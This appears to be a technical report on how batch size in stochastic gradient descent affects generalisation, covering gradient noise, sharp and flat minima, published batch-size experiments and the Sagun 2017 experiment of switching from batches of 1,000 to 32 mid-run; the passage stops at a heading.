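# Large-batch and small-batch training: the generalisation gap and the jump in training error when the method is switched mid-run

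## Batches, gradient noise and the curvature of the loss

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure for training a neural network, changes the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, in small steps until its outputs match a set of examples with known answers. Each step uses only some of the examples, called a batch. Typical batches held 32 to 512 examples when Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues published *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* in 2016. Engineers would like larger batches because many processors can share the work on a single batch, whereas successive batches must be processed in order. But large-batch training has often produced networks that do worse on new data, and a run that switches from large batches to small ones shows a sudden jump in its loss, the measure of its error on the training examples. Both observations are related to how noisy the steps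 are and how steeply the loss curves around the weights the network ends up with.

### The update and its noise

For one training example i, the loss ℓᵢ(w) measures how far the output of a network with weights w is from the right answer. In image classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The training loss L(w) is the average of ℓᵢ(w) over all n training examples. Its gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small move the opposite way lowers the loss.

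Gradient descent (GD) makes that move with the full gradient. SGD uses the average gradient of a random batch of B examples instead:

w ← w − η ĝ, where ĝ = (1/B) Σ gᵢ

Here gᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ(w) is the gradient from one example, the sum runs over the batch, and η is the learning rate. Some textbooks, including *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), use "SGD" only for B = 1 and "mini-batch" descent for 1 < B < n. Research papers mostly use "SGD" for any batch smaller than the whole training set, as this report does.

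The batch gradient is right on average. If every example has the same chance of entering the batch, the expected value of each gᵢ is ∇L(w), and so is the expected value of their mean. What B changes is the spread. Let C be the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients:

C = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ∇L)(gᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ

This time the sum runs over all n examples. For B independent draws the covariances add up to BC, and dividing a sum by B divides its covariance by B²:

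Cov(ĝ) = BC/B² = C/B

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove this and stress that changing the batch size rescales the noise without changing its shape. If the single-example gradients differ mainly along a few directions, the noise lies mainly along those directions at every batch size. For a batch that cannot contain the same example twice, they add a factor of 1 − B/n, which brings the noise to zero when the batch is the whole training set. With 50,000 examples, the factor is 0.98 at B = 1,000 and above 0.999 at B = 32, so C/B is accurate enough for the batch sizes that matter here.

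Going from batches of 1,000 to batches of 32 multiplies the variance of the gradient noise by about 31 and its typical size by about 5.6. The update multiplies the gradient estimate ĝ by the learning rate η, so the covariance of a step is η²C/B, where C is the single-example covariance and B is the batch size. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) therefore proposed raising η in proportion to √B, so that large-batch steps have as much noise as small-batch ones. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on training large language models, starts from the same covariance C to consider how large a batch is worth using.

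### Steps and epochs

One update is a step, and one pass through the training data is an epoch. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. An epoch therefore takes 50 steps at a batch size of B = 1,000 and 1,563 steps at B = 32, where the last batch is half full. Practitioners usually reshuffle the images before each epoch so that the batches differ from one pass to the next.

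Runs with different batch sizes can be compared after the same number of epochs or the same number of steps, but neither comparison is neutral. After ten epochs, the large-batch run has made 500 steps and the small-batch run 15,630. If both runs get 10,000 steps instead, the large-batch run makes 200 passes through the data and the small-batch run a little over six. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, argue for counting steps because the batch gradient ĝ has the same mean at every batch size B, so at one learning rate the two runs should take steps of comparable size. This holds only for the mean step. The expected squared length of ĝ is |∇L|² + tr(C)/B, where tr(C) is the sum of the gradient variances over all the weights, so noise makes small-batch steps longer, possibly much longer late in training, when ∇L is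 small.

### Equal fit, unequal predictions

Training error is the share of training examples that the network classifies wrongly. Test error is the same share on examples not used in training, and it estimates how the network will do on new data. Accuracy is 100% minus the error. Loss and error need not change together. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.51 on an example, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, yet both classify the example correctly.

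Two networks can fit the same training data perfectly and still differ on the test set. This happens because modern networks usually have more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit every example. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that, for m weights and n examples, the settings with no training error form a surface of m − n dimensions. For a million weights and 50,000 images, that is 950,000 dimensions. The training loss is equally low everywhere on this surface, so the starting weights and the training procedure determine where on it a run ends.

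*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) trained networks of one architecture on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled examples, whose size varied. All the networks reached zero error on the 10,000 images, but those trained with larger confusion sets had higher test error. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) found that SGD can also reach such bad solutions without any false labels in the training data when it starts from specially constructed weights. From ordinary random starts, SGD seems to avoid them. One possible reason is that bad solutions occupy less of weight space. In the experiments of *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), adding wrongly labelled examples amounting to only about 3% of the training set led to solutions that occupied a noticeably smaller region. Changing the batch size is a much milder intervention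 than adding false labels, and its effect on test accuracy is correspondingly smaller.

"Generalisation gap" has two meanings in this literature. Here, as in the work of Keskar and colleagues and Hoffer and colleagues, it means the shortfall in test accuracy of large-batch training compared with small-batch training when both fit the training data about equally well. Many other papers, including *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), use the term for the difference between test and training loss (or error) for a single network. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, define the gap more strictly, using the expected loss over the whole population of possible data, which test error only estimates.

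When two networks have the same training accuracy, the generalisation gap in the sense used here is the difference between their gaps in the second sense, training accuracy minus test accuracy. Suppose both reach 100% on the training set, and the large-batch network scores 80% on the test set and the small-batch one 83%. Their gaps in the second sense are 20 and 17 points, so the gap in the sense used here is 3 points. If the training accuracies differ, the difference between the two gaps no longer equals the difference in test accuracy, and part of the large-batch network's lower test score may only reflect a poorer fit to the training set.

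### Sharp and flat minima

For a single weight w, the loss L(w) = ½hw² is a parabola with its minimum at zero, slope hw, and second derivative h, which is the curvature. A displacement of 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if h = 1 and by 0.1 if h = 20. A minimum is called sharp if its curvature is large and flat if its curvature is small.

The idea that flat minima should do better on new data comes from this picture. The loss curve on new data differs slightly from the training curve. If its minimum lies a distance δ away, a network at the training minimum has a loss on new data ½hδ² above the minimum, and this excess grows with h. Keskar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a similar sketch. The argument assumes that δ is about the same for sharp and flat minima and that the two minima are equally deep on new data, though neither assumption is obvious.

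With many weights, the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, takes the place of h. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues λᵢ are the curvatures along them. Moving away from a minimum by dᵢ along each eigenvector raises the loss by roughly ½ Σ λᵢdᵢ². Sharpness, unless qualified, means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the full training loss. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, and say they do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation. Keskar and colleagues instead measured the largest rise in loss within a small box around the solution, which tracks the largest eigenvalue if the box is small enough.

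Sharpness describes the curvature in one direction, and most other directions are flat. Sagun and colleagues computed all the eigenvalues of the Hessian for a network of about 5,000 weights and found that nearly all were close to zero and a few were large. When they trained small networks on artificial data with between 2 and 50 classes, the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes. Their explanation for the near-zero eigenvalues is that, near a good fit, the Hessian is approximately a sum of n matrices, one for each training example, each with curvature in only one direction. With m weights, at least m − n of that sum's eigenvalues must be zero.

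### Basins and barriers

Two solutions share a basin if they can be joined by a path along which the loss does not rise above its level at the ends. A rise above that level is called a barrier. With a single weight there is only one path between two solutions, so a hump between two dips in the loss always separates them. With many weights, another path may go around the hump.

The usual test of whether two solutions w₁ and w₂ share a basin is to compute the loss along the straight line between them, L((1 − α)w₁ + αw₂) for α from 0 to 1, and look for a hump. If the loss stays low all along the line, the solutions share a basin. If it rises, they may still share one, because a curved path might avoid the hump. The symmetries of networks make such false alarms likely. As Sagun and colleagues point out, exchanging two units in a layer, along with their connections, gives exactly the same function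 at a different point in weight space, and the loss can rise along the line between the two copies.

Two points in the same basin can differ in sharpness. For example, the loss L(x, y) = ½(1 + x²)y², with weights x and y, is zero everywhere on the line y = 0, so this line is the floor of a single valley with no barrier along it. The curvature across the floor is 1 + x², which rises from 1 at x = 0 to 26 at x = 5.

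### When gradient descent diverges

On the parabola ½hw² the gradient is hw, so one step of gradient descent gives

w ← w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive h means h < 2/η. Above this limit every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20:

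| Curvature h | Factor 1 − ηh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | The distance halves at each step |
| 15 | −0.5 | Each step overshoots, but the distance still halves |
| 20 | −1 | The weight jumps between two points for ever |
| 25 | −1.5 | The distance grows by half at each step |

With several weights, a quadratic loss behaves like a separate parabola along each eigenvector of the Hessian. As the step size η increases, gradient descent diverges first along the steepest parabola. Cohen and colleagues give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 gradient descent converges in both directions, but at η = 0.11 it diverges along the steep one while still converging along the flat one. The sharpness therefore determines whether gradient descent is stable at a given step size. Standard momentum, which carries a fraction β of each step over into the next, raises the sharpness limit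 to (2 + 2β)/η, or 38 for η = 0.1 and β = 0.9. These limits apply to the full gradient, and small batches add further conditions.

The loss of a real network is only locally quadratic, so crossing the limit does not necessarily ruin the run. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network by full gradient descent at η = 0.01, where the limit is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing more and more widely along the steepest direction, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss then continued to fall unevenly while the sharpness hovered around the limit. Not every run reaches the limit. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, tried a wide range of learning rates on CIFAR-10 and found that the limit determined the sharpness only at the highest rates.

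The valley ½(1 + x²)y² shows how a run can recover. Suppose gradient descent starts at x = 5 and y = 0.01, near the valley floor, with η = 0.1. The curvature of 26 is over the limit of 20, so each step multiplies y by about −1.6, and within 11 steps the loss climbs from 0.0013 to about 13. But the loss also has a slope along the valley, xy², which becomes steep once y is large and moves the point towards smaller x. When x falls below about 4.4, the curvature across the valley is under 20 and y starts to shrink. By the fifteenth step the loss is lower than at the start, and the point comes to rest near x = 3.2, where the curvature is about 11. The loss rises ten-thousandfold and comes down again, although there is no barrier between the start and end points.

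## How large the gap is and when it disappears

The best-known measurements of the generalisation gap come from Keskar and colleagues. They trained six networks to classify images or speech sounds, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training data (5,000 or 6,000 images, or about 72,000 speech samples). All runs used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradient. They trained each network from five different sets of random weights, and each run ended only when its loss stopped improving.

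| Network | Data | Test accuracy, batch 256 | Test accuracy, 10% batch | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, fully connected | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 0.22 |
| F2, fully connected | TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 4.57 |
| C1, shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 2.78 |
| C2, deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 1.98 |
| C3, shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 49.58% | 46.45% | 3.13 |
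| C4, deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 5.27 |

The gap is close to zero on MNIST, where almost any network does well, and between two and five points elsewhere. Test accuracy mostly varied by half a point or less between starts, so chance cannot explain the larger gaps. A poorer fit to the training data cannot explain them either, except perhaps in part for F2. Training accuracy was above 98% everywhere, and for the other five networks it differed by less than half a point between the two batch sizes. Test accuracy never peaked and then fell, so overtraining is not the cause and stopping earlier would not have helped.

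Keskar and colleagues also trained F2 and C1 for 100 epochs at many batch sizes. Test accuracy dropped markedly above a batch size of about 15,000 for F2 and about 500 for C1, or roughly 2% and 1% of the training data. These thresholds are harder to interpret than the results in the table, because networks trained with larger batches took fewer steps in the same 100 epochs.

The gap shrank when Keskar and colleagues trained the four image networks with data augmentation, using randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images. The large-batch networks then trailed the small-batch ones by 1.1 points on C1 and 1.5 on C3, but led slightly on C2 and by nearly three points on C4. Keskar and colleagues did not consider this a full remedy because the large-batch solutions were still sharp.

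The claim that large batches generalise worse can mean three things. The first is that they do worse when all other settings stay the same. The second is that they do worse after the same number of epochs, and so the same amount of computation, even if the learning rate changes with the batch size. The third is that they do worse however long one trains and however carefully one chooses the settings. Only in the third case would large batches themselves cause the gap. The experiments of Keskar and colleagues cannot establish this because they used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, as *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out.

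### Changing the settings one at a time

Hoffer and colleagues trained three of Keskar's networks and three others by SGD with momentum, using batches of 4,096 instead of the usual 128 (256 for one network). When they left the small-batch settings unchanged, the larger batches lowered accuracy by between one and ten points. They then made three changes, adding each to the ones before.

The first change was the square-root scaling described earlier, which multiplied the learning rate by √32, or about 5.7, for most of the networks. The length of the gradient was also limited to keep the first steps from diverging.

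The second change was to batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks. For each unit, it subtracts the average output over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. The network's output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch, so the batch size affects the loss itself as well as the noise in its gradient. Hoffer and colleagues split each large batch into groups of 128 and normalised each group separately, which they called ghost batch normalisation.

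Finally, they trained for 32 times as many epochs (16 times for the network with the 256-image baseline), so that the large-batch run took as many steps as the small-batch one.

| Network and data | Small batch | Batch 4,096 | + learning rate | + ghost normalisation | + equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| C1, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
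| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| C3, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

How much each change helped depended on the network. For ResNet-44, a 44-layer network, adjusting the learning rate recovered 3.2 of the 6.7 lost points, ghost normalisation recovered 1.2, and the extra steps recovered the rest. Ghost normalisation gained almost three points on VGG but almost nothing on C1 and C3. When large-batch training ran for as many steps as small-batch training, five of the six networks did better than with small batches, and the sixth came within 0.13 points.

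Hoffer and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from taking too few steps. In their runs, the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of steps at every batch size, so a run with 1/32 as many steps ended closer to where it began. They also found that continuing at the initial high learning rate improved the final accuracy even after the error on held-out data had stopped falling. This may be why the large-batch runs of Keskar and colleagues still generalised worse even though their loss had stopped improving.

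With batches 32 times as large and the same number of steps, the remedy processes 32 times as many images as small-batch training. It therefore needs far more computation and saves no time. The comparison also favours the large-batch network, which has seen each image 32 times as often. The result is still good evidence that the gap is avoidable.

### The same number of epochs

Large batches save time without extra computation only if they do as well as small batches in the same number of epochs. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, 2017) achieved this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained the 50-layer network ResNet-50 for 90 epochs at every batch size. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 8,192 reduced the number of steps from about 450,000 to about 14,000. With 256 processors instead of 8, training took one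 hour instead of 29.

Their main change was to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. To see why this might work, compare k small-batch steps with one step on all k batches together:

k small steps: w − η [ĝ₁(w₀) + ĝ₂(w₁) + … + ĝₖ(wₖ₋₁)]

one large step: w − η′ (1/k) [ĝ₁(w₀) + ĝ₂(w₀) + … + ĝₖ(w₀)]

Here w = w₀ is the common starting point, ĝⱼ is the gradient of batch j, and η′ is the learning rate of the large step. The bracketed terms differ only in that the small steps compute each gradient at the current weights, while the large step computes them all at w₀. If the gradients hardly change over k steps, the two results agree when η′ = kη.

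This assumption fails early in training because the weights change fast. Goyal and colleagues therefore began at the small-batch learning rate of 0.1 and raised it gradually to 3.2 over the first five epochs, a procedure called warm-up. They also computed batch normalisation over groups of 32 images at every batch size. The errors below are on held-out images, averaged over five runs.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Error |
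|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1, unchanged | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57, square-root rule with gradual warm-up | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2, no warm-up | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 for five epochs, then 3.2 at once | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2, gradual warm-up | 23.74% |

The last row is within 0.14 points of the small-batch result, about the size of the variation between runs. The error began to rise at batch sizes above 8,192. Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, later reached 74.9% accuracy in 15 minutes with batches of about 32,000, using a more elaborate warm-up and other changes. That is below the 76.3% that Goyal and colleagues reached at 8,192.

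Much of the large-batch error that Goyal and colleagues removed came from fitting the training data less well, so it was not a generalisation gap in the sense used here. Without warm-up, the large-batch network's error was 1.2 points higher than the small-batch network's on held-out images and 2.1 points higher on the training data. At batch sizes of 16,000 and more, the held-out error rose again for the same reason, and the training error was also higher throughout the run. With gradual warm-up at a batch size of 8,192, the training curves matched after about 20 epochs and the held-out errors matched at the end.

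Masters and Luschi (2018), in *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks*, also held the number of epochs fixed but came to the opposite recommendation. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, trying a wide range of learning rates at each batch size. The best results mostly came from batches of 2 to 32 images on the two CIFAR datasets and 16 to 64 on ImageNet. Gradual warm-up helped the larger batches, but the smallest batches still did best. One 32-layer network without batch normalisation did not learn at any learning rate with batches of 16 or more, and reached at most 76% accuracy with smaller ones.

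Their explanation starts from the same formula as the linear rule. If the learning rate is η = Br, where r is the learning rate per example, the covariance of a step, η²C/B, becomes r²BC, so under linear scaling the noise in each step grows with the batch size. In their experiments, the range of r that gave stable training narrowed as B grew, and the best value of r often worked only with small batches. This is consistent with the stability limit for the full gradient, since linear scaling raises η and so lowers the sharpness at which training becomes unstable.

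Batch normalisation does not account for these results. When Masters and Luschi varied the normalisation groups separately from the batches, groups of 4 or 8 images worked best on the CIFAR data at every batch size they tried, but smaller batches generally still gave better accuracy. The lack of momentum, which they left out because its best value depends on the batch size, matters more. Shallue and colleagues repeated part of the work with an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tuned the momentum as well. With plain SGD, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps needed only up to a batch size of 16. With Nesterov momentum, this continued up to 256. A larger batch can match a smaller one in the same number of epochs only while this halving continues, so the best batch size that Masters and Luschi found depends heavily on their choice of optimiser.

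### Tuning each batch size separately

No simple rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size works everywhere. Square-root scaling did poorly on ImageNet, while Hoffer and colleagues found linear scaling less effective on CIFAR-10. Shallue and colleagues therefore searched for the best learning rate, momentum and learning-rate schedule separately at each batch size, usually with 100 trials. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, data and algorithm, and counted the steps each batch size needed to reach a set error on held-out data.

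In every case the number of steps at first halved with each doubling of the batch size, then fell more slowly, and finally stopped falling, but it never rose. The halving ended at batch sizes from 16 to 8,192, depending on the problem. The best learning rate usually increased with the batch size, but it often followed neither the linear nor the square-root rule, and in some cases it decreased. A study that tunes the learning rate at one batch size and uses a rule for the others therefore gives an advantage to the batch size at which it tuned. Shallue and colleagues raise this objection to the studies by Keskar, Hoffer and Goyal.

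The result also depends on how training length is limited. Larger batches reached a lower error when the number of steps was fixed, and smaller batches did when the number of epochs was fixed. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, were the only data sets on which Shallue and colleagues could train until the error had almost stopped improving at every batch size. The remaining differences were so small that chance might account for them. Even on these easy data sets, reaching that point took millions of steps for small batches and thousands of epochs for large ones, with up to 25 hours per combination of settings.

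This is the most direct test of whether large batches do worse after full tuning, and it found no such effect, but it used only two simple image datasets. On a language task, the error was still falling when the longest practical runs ended, so the comparison there again depended on the budget.

Their results on ImageNet show that tuning the learning rate and momentum may not be enough. With batches of more than 16,384, ResNet-50 did not reach the target error of 25% within the budget until they added label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label slightly less than full certainty. Label smoothing is a form of regularisation, meaning that it discourages the network from fitting the peculiarities of its training examples. It lowered the error by up to a percentage point at large batch sizes and made no visible difference at small ones. A stronger penalty on large weights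 and artificial noise in the gradients did not have the same benefit. This suggests that the noise of small batches also regularises, and that large-batch training sometimes needs a substitute.

### One batch of 50,000 images

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, looked for such a substitute in the extreme case where every batch is the whole training set. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random crops and mirror images. Ordinary SGD with batches of 128 reached 95.70% on held-out images after 300 epochs, or 117,000 steps. Using all 50,000 images for each step, with the other settings unchanged, reduced this to 75.42%. They then closed the gap in stages:

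| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, settings unchanged | 300 | 75.42% |
| + longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| + gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| + gradient penalty, blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| + gradient penalty with blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 94.97% |
| + doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

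The new schedule raised the learning rate to 0.4 over 400 steps and then lowered it slowly to 0.1. The linear rule would have given a learning rate of 39. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length, here 0.25, to that length, which limits how far the weights can move in one step. Clipping helped because the full-batch runs were close to the stability limit and had sudden spikes in loss. It did not prevent all the spikes, but it gained more than six points.

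With clipping, the full-batch runs reached about the same training loss as SGD, but their test error was still about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD. This remaining difference of about two points is a generalisation gap in the strict sense. The other 18 points of the original deficit came at least partly from a poor fit to the training data.

To close the remaining gap, Geiping and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

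L(w) + (η/4) · (1/K) Σ |ĝ_b(w)|²

Geiping and colleagues split the training set into K blocks, and ĝ_b is the average gradient of block b. The blocks never change, so computing the penalty involves no random choices. Earlier mathematical work had shown that SGD with a finite learning rate behaves on average roughly as if it were minimising this altered loss, so they replaced the noise with an explicit version of its average effect.

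The penalty depends on |ĝ_b|², which is about |∇L|² + tr(C)/B for a typical block of B examples, by the formula given earlier. Here tr(C) measures how much the gradients of single examples differ. The penalty therefore favours weights at which the full gradient is small and the gradients of single examples are similar. The tr(C)/B term is larger for smaller blocks, which fits the gain from using blocks of 32. The penalty is also proportional to the learning rate η, so doubling η doubled its strength. Without the penalty, doubling η slightly lowered the accuracy.

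Adding the same penalty to ordinary SGD raised its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs, as expected if SGD already has the effect that the penalty imitates. Adding noise to the full gradient was much less successful. In the original 300-step runs, one kind of noise raised accuracy from 75% to 79% and another lowered it to 61%.

The random crops and mirror images were the only remaining source of randomness. Without them, full-batch training reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its standard settings and 90.07% for SGD with a doubled learning rate. Geiping and colleagues then made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on this fixed set. Full-batch training, which now had no randomness beyond the choice of starting weights, reached 95.11% in a single run, and SGD reached 95.20%. With random crops, the recipe also worked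 on larger networks. On ResNet-50 it scored 96.06%, compared with 95.65% for SGD.

These results show that a network can generalise well on CIFAR-10 without gradient noise. Noise may still affect generalisation in ordinary training, since the penalty was designed to copy its effect. Full-batch training also took more computation than SGD, because it went through the data ten times as often and needed extra gradient computations for the penalty.

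### Results from 2025 and 2026

The gap still appears without special measures. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) reports it for Wide-ResNet-28-4, an image network, trained with batches of 128 and 8,192 and the learning rate scaled by the square-root rule. Test loss exceeded training loss by 0.180 with the small batches and by 0.306 with the large ones. The training losses were similar, so the large-batch networks did worse on new images. Because the learning rate was set by a scaling rule, it is unclear how much tuning it separately for each batch size would have reduced the gap.

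*Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) analyses artificial data with two classes, where each input has one part that reveals the class and another that is pure noise. It proves that under certain conditions large-batch training with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, reaches zero training error but does hardly better than guessing on new data, because the network fits the noise instead of the informative part. Large batches are therefore not always harmless, but the proof does not show how often real data meet these conditions.

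Developers often train language models on each piece of text only once, so the models have little opportunity to memorise it, and the loss on a fresh batch already measures performance on new text. The relevant comparison is therefore how low the loss gets for a given amount of text. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences, each 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Their smallest model had 30 million weights and trained on 600 million tokens, which is about 1.2 million steps at a batch size of 1 and fewer than 300 at 4,096. They tuned the settings of four optimisers at every batch size, and all four did best with the smallest batches. The comparison held the amount of data fixed, a condition under which Shallue and colleagues had also found an advantage for small batches.

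Batch size had a more striking effect on how precisely the settings had to be chosen. With Adam at a batch size of 1, the loss stayed close to its best value over the whole range of learning rates and averaging settings they tried. At large batch sizes, it rose steeply as the settings moved away from the best ones. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, batch sizes of 1 and 512 reached a similar lowest loss, but far more combinations of settings came close to it at a batch size of 1. Masters and Luschi had also seen the range of good settings narrow for image networks as the batches grew. Shallue and colleagues had seen this only when the number of epochs was fixed; with a fixed number of steps, the range widened. So when the amount of data is fixed, incomplete tuning is more likely to hurt the large batches and make the gap look bigger than it is.

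Small batches can also do worse because settings were left unchanged. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and a setting called β₂ determines how quickly old values fade. If β₂ stays the same while the batches shrink, the average covers less text and becomes noisier. Marek and colleagues keep the amount of text constant by raising β₂ to the power B′/B when the batch size changes from B to B′. A value of 0.95 at a batch size of 512 becomes 0.9999 at a batch size of 1. An earlier study with β₂ fixed had found that batches of 16 and 32 did worse than batches of 128 and 256. Marek and colleagues reproduced that result and then removed the difference by changing β₂ alone.

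Their largest comparison, on a model with 1.3 billion weights, is weaker evidence. Adam with a batch size of 1 beat a baseline with a batch size of 512, but the baseline used published default settings because tuning it would have taken too much compute. On GPT-2, where they did tune the learning rate, the two performed equally well. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, calls for similar caution. It compares batch sizes from 4 to 256 on a fixed number of examples and chooses 64, but notes that the learning rate was the same throughout, so the test does not isolate the effect of the batch size.

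The original kind of gap can return when a language model sees the same text many times. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models repeatedly on a limited pool of text and compared the best run at each batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and a pool of one billion tokens, the loss on held-out text was 2.977 at a batch size of 64 and 3.124 at 512. Two smaller models also had a lower loss at 64, by 0.04 and 0.08. With larger batches, the held-out loss was further above the training loss and began to rise earlier, which is consistent with small-batch noise limiting memorisation. Batches that were too small also gave worse results, because the model fitted the text less well. The choice of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, mattered more at some batch sizes than at others. Another regulariser might still close the gap at 512, as label smoothing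 helped large batches on ImageNet.

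## The 2017 experiment: from batches of 1,000 to batches of 32

Sagun and colleagues changed the batch size from 1,000 to 32 within a single training run, whereas most comparisons of batch sizes use separate runs. They were testing Keskar and colleagues' explanation of the generalisation gap, which is that large-batch training settles in a sharp minimum and cannot leave its basin because the gradient noise is too weak. In this explanation, the stronger noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins until they reach a flat one that they cannot leave.

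If this is right, switching a finished large-batch run to small batches should move the weights from a sharp basin to a flatter one. The training loss should rise as the weights leave the first basin and fall as they enter the second. There should then be a loss barrier between the weights at the switch and the weights at the end.

Keskar and colleagues had tried the opposite switch, from small batches to large. They trained with batches of 256 for 100 epochs, saved the weights after every epoch, and started a 100-epoch large-batch run from each saved point. The large-batch runs that started after only a few small-batch epochs generalised no better than usual and ended at sharp solutions. Those that started later had better test accuracy and lower sharpness, apparently because small-batch training had already reached a flat region. The experiment did not show what small batches would do to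 a large-batch solution.

### Two pitfalls

Sagun and colleagues compared the two batch sizes by number of steps rather than epochs, and used the same learning rate for both. A large-batch network takes fewer steps per epoch, so it may look different in a comparison by epochs for that reason alone. Keskar and colleagues had plotted accuracy against epochs, and many researchers measure progress only once per epoch to save computation.

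An earlier experiment on handwritten digits supported this choice. GD and SGD with the same learning rate had reached the same training loss after the same number of steps, but *Over-Parametrization in Deep Learning* (Sagun, 2017) reports that SGD did slightly better on new digits. With a network of about 43,000 weights, SGD made 256 test errors on average, compared with 299 for GD. With about 450,000 weights, SGD made 174 and GD made 194.

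Comparing runs after equal numbers of steps removes the advantage small batches get from taking more steps, but their steps are still longer because they are noisier. Hoffer and colleagues found that the random part of a step was typically orders of magnitude larger than the average step. If that was also true here, a step at a batch size of 32 was about 5.6 times as long as one at 1,000.

The other mistake is to take any rise in loss along a straight line between two separately trained networks as a sign that they lie in different basins. The networks' hidden units may be in a different order, which could cause a rise by itself. Keskar and colleagues drew such lines between a small-batch and a large-batch solution picked at random from their separate runs.

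A tiny network shows the effect. Suppose that it has one input x and two hidden units, and that its output is

f(x) = max(0, b₁x) + max(0, b₂x)

With the weights (b₁, b₂) = (1, −1), the output is |x|, because one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. The weights (−1, 1) swap the two units and give the same output. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x. If the correct output is |x|, the loss is zero at both ends of the line and high in the middle, even though the networks at the two ends compute the same function. A hump in the loss between a large-batch and a small-batch network could have the same cause and have nothing to do with batch size.

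Switching the batch size in an already trained network makes units much less likely to trade roles between the large-batch and small-batch solutions. The small-batch part starts from the final weights of the large-batch part, so each unit begins in the same role, and the weights then move away in small steps. Sagun and colleagues describe this as only a partial remedy, since units could in principle still trade roles during the small-batch part.

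The first version of Sagun and colleagues' paper, from June 2017, does not mention the order of the units. It gives a simpler reason for avoiding separate runs: random starting points in a space of many dimensions are almost always at right angles to each other, so it would be no surprise if training from them led to different basins.

### The design

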